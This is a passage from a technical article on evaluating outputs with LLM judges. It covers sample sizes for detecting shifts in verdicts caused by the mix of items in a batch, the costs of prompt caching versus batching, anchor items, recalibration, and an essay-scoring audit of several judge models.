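Here n is the number of judgments in each arm, p₁ and p₂ are the shares flagged in the two arms, and δ is the difference between them. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false positive. For a rise from 50% to 55%, n is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 judgments per arm, which rounds up to about 1,600 to allow for a few unusable answers. A rise from 50% to 60% would need about 385 per arm.

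These have to be independent judgments, and 40 calls on each of 40 replies don't count as 1,600. When the same replies appear in both arms, the uncertainty depends on two things:

variance of the measured shift = (variation between items + noise between calls / K) / n

In this formula, n is the number of replies and K is the number of calls per reply in each arm. More calls per reply reduce the noise, but not the variation in the shift from one reply to another. Suppose the shift has a standard deviation of 20 points across replies (a variance of 0.04), and the noise term is 0.46. With 1,600 replies judged once per arm, the experiment can detect a shift of about 5 points. With 40 replies judged 40 times per arm, the smallest detectable shift is about 10 points, and even unlimited calls on those 40 replies would lower it only to about 9.

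Each call should also draw a new set of 40 neighbours, because a single odd neighbour can shift the verdicts on all the test replies that share it. In Miller's data, allowing for groups of related items made the standard error up to three times as large. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples whole groups and includes McNemar's test, which compares the flips in one direction with those in the other. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the usual confidence intervals become unreliable below a few hundred data points, so a small pilot can't replace the full experiment.

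Some models report the probability of each possible answer. If the judge answers without reasoning first, the experimenter can use the probability of "flawed" in place of a sampled verdict. This removes the noise term, so about 126 replies would be enough in the same example. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't have the same effect. The judge would then always flag an item that it had a 55% chance of flagging, so a rise to 60% wouldn't show, while a rise from 49% to 51% would look like a complete reversal. Miller advises against using temperature 0 unless that is the setting being studied.

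With a 2,000-token rubric and 150-token replies, the 23 arms need 36,800 calls and about 290 million input tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a half-price rate for requests that don't need an immediate response. At that rate, the input would cost about $15 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $1,160 with the flagship Claude Fable 5.2. Output would cost extra, and including 800 labelled replies per arm would add another 50%. Finding the borderline replies could use more tokens than the experiment, because if one reply in ten is borderline, the judge has to screen 16,000 candidates ten times each.

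### Judging each item alone

Isolated evaluation prevents mix effects whichever view is right, and Zhou and colleagues recommend it for student reports.

The extra cost of judging items separately, which is the usual objection to it, comes from repeating the instructions. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) points out that batching saves only on these, because the items and the output cost the same either way. Prompt caching reduces the cost of repeating them. The provider stores the model's processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. Only the shared text is reused, so caching a rubric doesn't add other items to the context.

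Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for cached text on most models, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 2.5% on Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges 10% on most recent models and 5% on four of the newest, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Google Cloud automatically discounts cached text by 90%. Anthropic and OpenAI charge at least 25% more than the normal input price to store the text, but only once if the requests keep coming.

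The table compares the input cost of judging 1,000 replies of 150 tokens each, again with a 2,000-token rubric. Costs are in thousands of input tokens at full price.

| Method | No caching | Cached text at 10% | Cached text at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply per prompt | 2,150 | 352 | 252 |
| Batches of 25 | 230 | 160 | 156 |
| Batches of 25 plus two anchor items | 242 | 172 | 168 |
| Batches of 25, two reshuffled passes | 460 | 318 | 310 |
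| Batches of 25, five reshuffled passes | 1,150 | 792 | 772 |

Without caching, judging items in isolation costs more than nine times as much as judging them in a batch. Caching lowers the ratio to 2.2 or 1.6, removing at least 90% of the saving from batching. If the judge also writes 200 tokens of reasoning per reply, which Anthropic bills at five times the input price, then at the 10% rate isolation costs only about 17% more than batching.

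The discount is easy to miss without noticing. OpenAI's recent models cache only text of at least 1,024 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed at least 4,096 tokens in June 2026, so Anthropic would have charged full price for a 2,000-token rubric every time without returning an error. Requests sent at the same moment also miss the cache, because the stored text becomes available only after the first response begins. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's top-level instructions field goes after the input and never gets the discount, so the rubric belongs in the first developer message.

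A developer with a short rubric can lengthen it to reach the minimum. OpenAI calculates that expanding a rubric of 221 tokens or more to 1,024 saves money within ten requests. Worked examples are the obvious material to add, but an unbalanced set can also shift a judge's threshold.

Batching can also lead to unusable answers. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that with ten items per prompt, Gemma 4 26B returned unusable answers for 72% of the items in one task, and GPT-5.5 did so for 68% in another. Ten-item prompts made classification only about 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast for models run on the researcher's own hardware.

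### Controlling the mix

Some tasks benefit from comparing replies, and some developers will batch them regardless. Shuffling the replies first is easy, and it stops those from one chatbot or one customer from always sharing a batch. Shuffled batches still vary widely. If 20% of the stream is flawed, about 97% of random batches of 40 contain between 3 and 13 flawed replies. The share of flawed replies varies less in larger batches, and a developer with rough scores from an earlier pass can use them to spread the weak replies evenly.

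Neither method helps when the whole stream improves. The developer could then hold the mix steady by adding replies already known to be flawed. If the flawed share of the stream falls from 20% to 5%, adding six of these to every 32 new replies brings the batch back to 20%. Their flaws should be similar to those in the stream, because much worse replies would widen the range of quality and could themselves shift the judge's threshold. This suggestion is an extrapolation from how the mix seems to affect verdicts, and a developer should check it against verdicts on replies judged one at a time before relying on it.

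Telling the judge to ignore the mix would be simpler, but instructions have worked poorly in related studies. In the screening study, stating the true prevalence hardly helped. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested reminders to take all 2,000 items in a prompt into account, which changed accuracy only slightly. Instructions that the three models wrote for themselves made all of them less accurate. The task in that paper was to name the most common label, so its results apply only loosely to item-by-item judging.

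### Judging the items again in new batches

Reshuffling the replies between passes and averaging the verdicts removes part of a mix effect. If each pass reorders the same batch of 25 replies, averaging reduces the effect of order, but the mix stays the same. If each pass randomly divides the replies into new batches, each reply's neighbours also change, and the effects of unusually mixed batches tend to cancel out. Averaging over more passes doesn't remove a shift caused by the mix of the whole stream.

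The pooling results with search passages are still the best evidence that this improves accuracy. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) tested a loosely related method on multiple-choice questions. Showing small models the answer options in a new random order and combining the results raised accuracy by 0.40 to 1.05 percentage points.

Caching has reduced the money that batching saves. As the table shows, two reshuffled passes cost about as much as judging every reply alone, and five cost more than twice as much. Judging each reply alone is therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants to avoid a mix effect. Repeated batches make sense where comparing items improves the verdicts.

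### Anchor items

An anchor is an item of known quality that the judge sees repeatedly. If its score changes, the judge or its context has changed. The best test of this idea so far is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a pre-registered audit published in August 2026. In it, 12 judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays.

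The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The average score changed in every pair, by 19 to 133 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays.

Anchors can also correct a judge. Sunkavalli subtracted each judge's average error on human-scored anchors from its other scores:

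| Anchor essays | Typical error on other essays |
|---|---|
| None | 191 points |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

With 30 to 100 anchors, the correction therefore removes most of the error it can, but that is only about a sixth of the total. One severe judge put 57% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600 before the correction and 26% after it, which is still far too many for an unsupervised examiner.

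Sunkavalli added the anchor tests after registering the plan, so they are exploratory. They concern changes of model version, so using anchors for mix effects is an extension. A new version affects every call, but a mix affects only the batch that contains it, so the anchors have to be judged inside ordinary batches. They should also be close to the threshold, since verdicts on clearly good or bad items hardly change.

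Twenty anchors would be too few for yes-or-no verdicts, which carry much less information than the audit's averages of three scores on a fine scale. If the developer already knows precisely how often the judge flags the anchors in isolation, detecting a five-point shift near 50% takes about 800 anchor verdicts. Putting two anchors in each of 400 batches would provide that many and add about 7% to the cost with caching.

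### Recalibrating when prevalence changes

Anchors can show that a threshold has moved, but correcting for a judge's errors requires error rates measured on labelled replies in batches with the current mix. This makes recalibration the most laborious remedy, because people have to supply the labels. Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 10% to within two points either way takes roughly 860 sound replies. Sensitivity is harder to measure when flaws are rare, because at 5% prevalence people have to label about 2,000 random replies to find 100 flawed ones.

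Movement in the anchors or in a small, regular sample of human labels is a better sign that the judge needs recalibrating than a change in the share of flagged replies. A developer could also use the labelled arms of the experiment to measure the error rates at several prevalences in advance, then look up the pair for the current prevalence. This would work only while the flaws stayed about as easy to spot as they were in the experiment.

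### What isolation cannot fix

In Sunkavalli's audit, the judges scored one essay per call, so no other essay could affect a score. Their standards still differed widely. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so comparing their rankings would not have revealed this difference. Repeated calls made the scores more stable but not more accurate.

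A judge carries the standard it learned in training into every fresh context, as did the safety judges that kept applying their own definition of "unsafe" when the definition changed. Judging each reply in isolation also can't undo a shift that has already reached the judge's training labels, rubric or stored examples. To prevent that, the developer has to have the earlier judge label each reply in isolation too, and compare a sample of its labels with verdicts from people who judged the same replies outside a lopsided batch.
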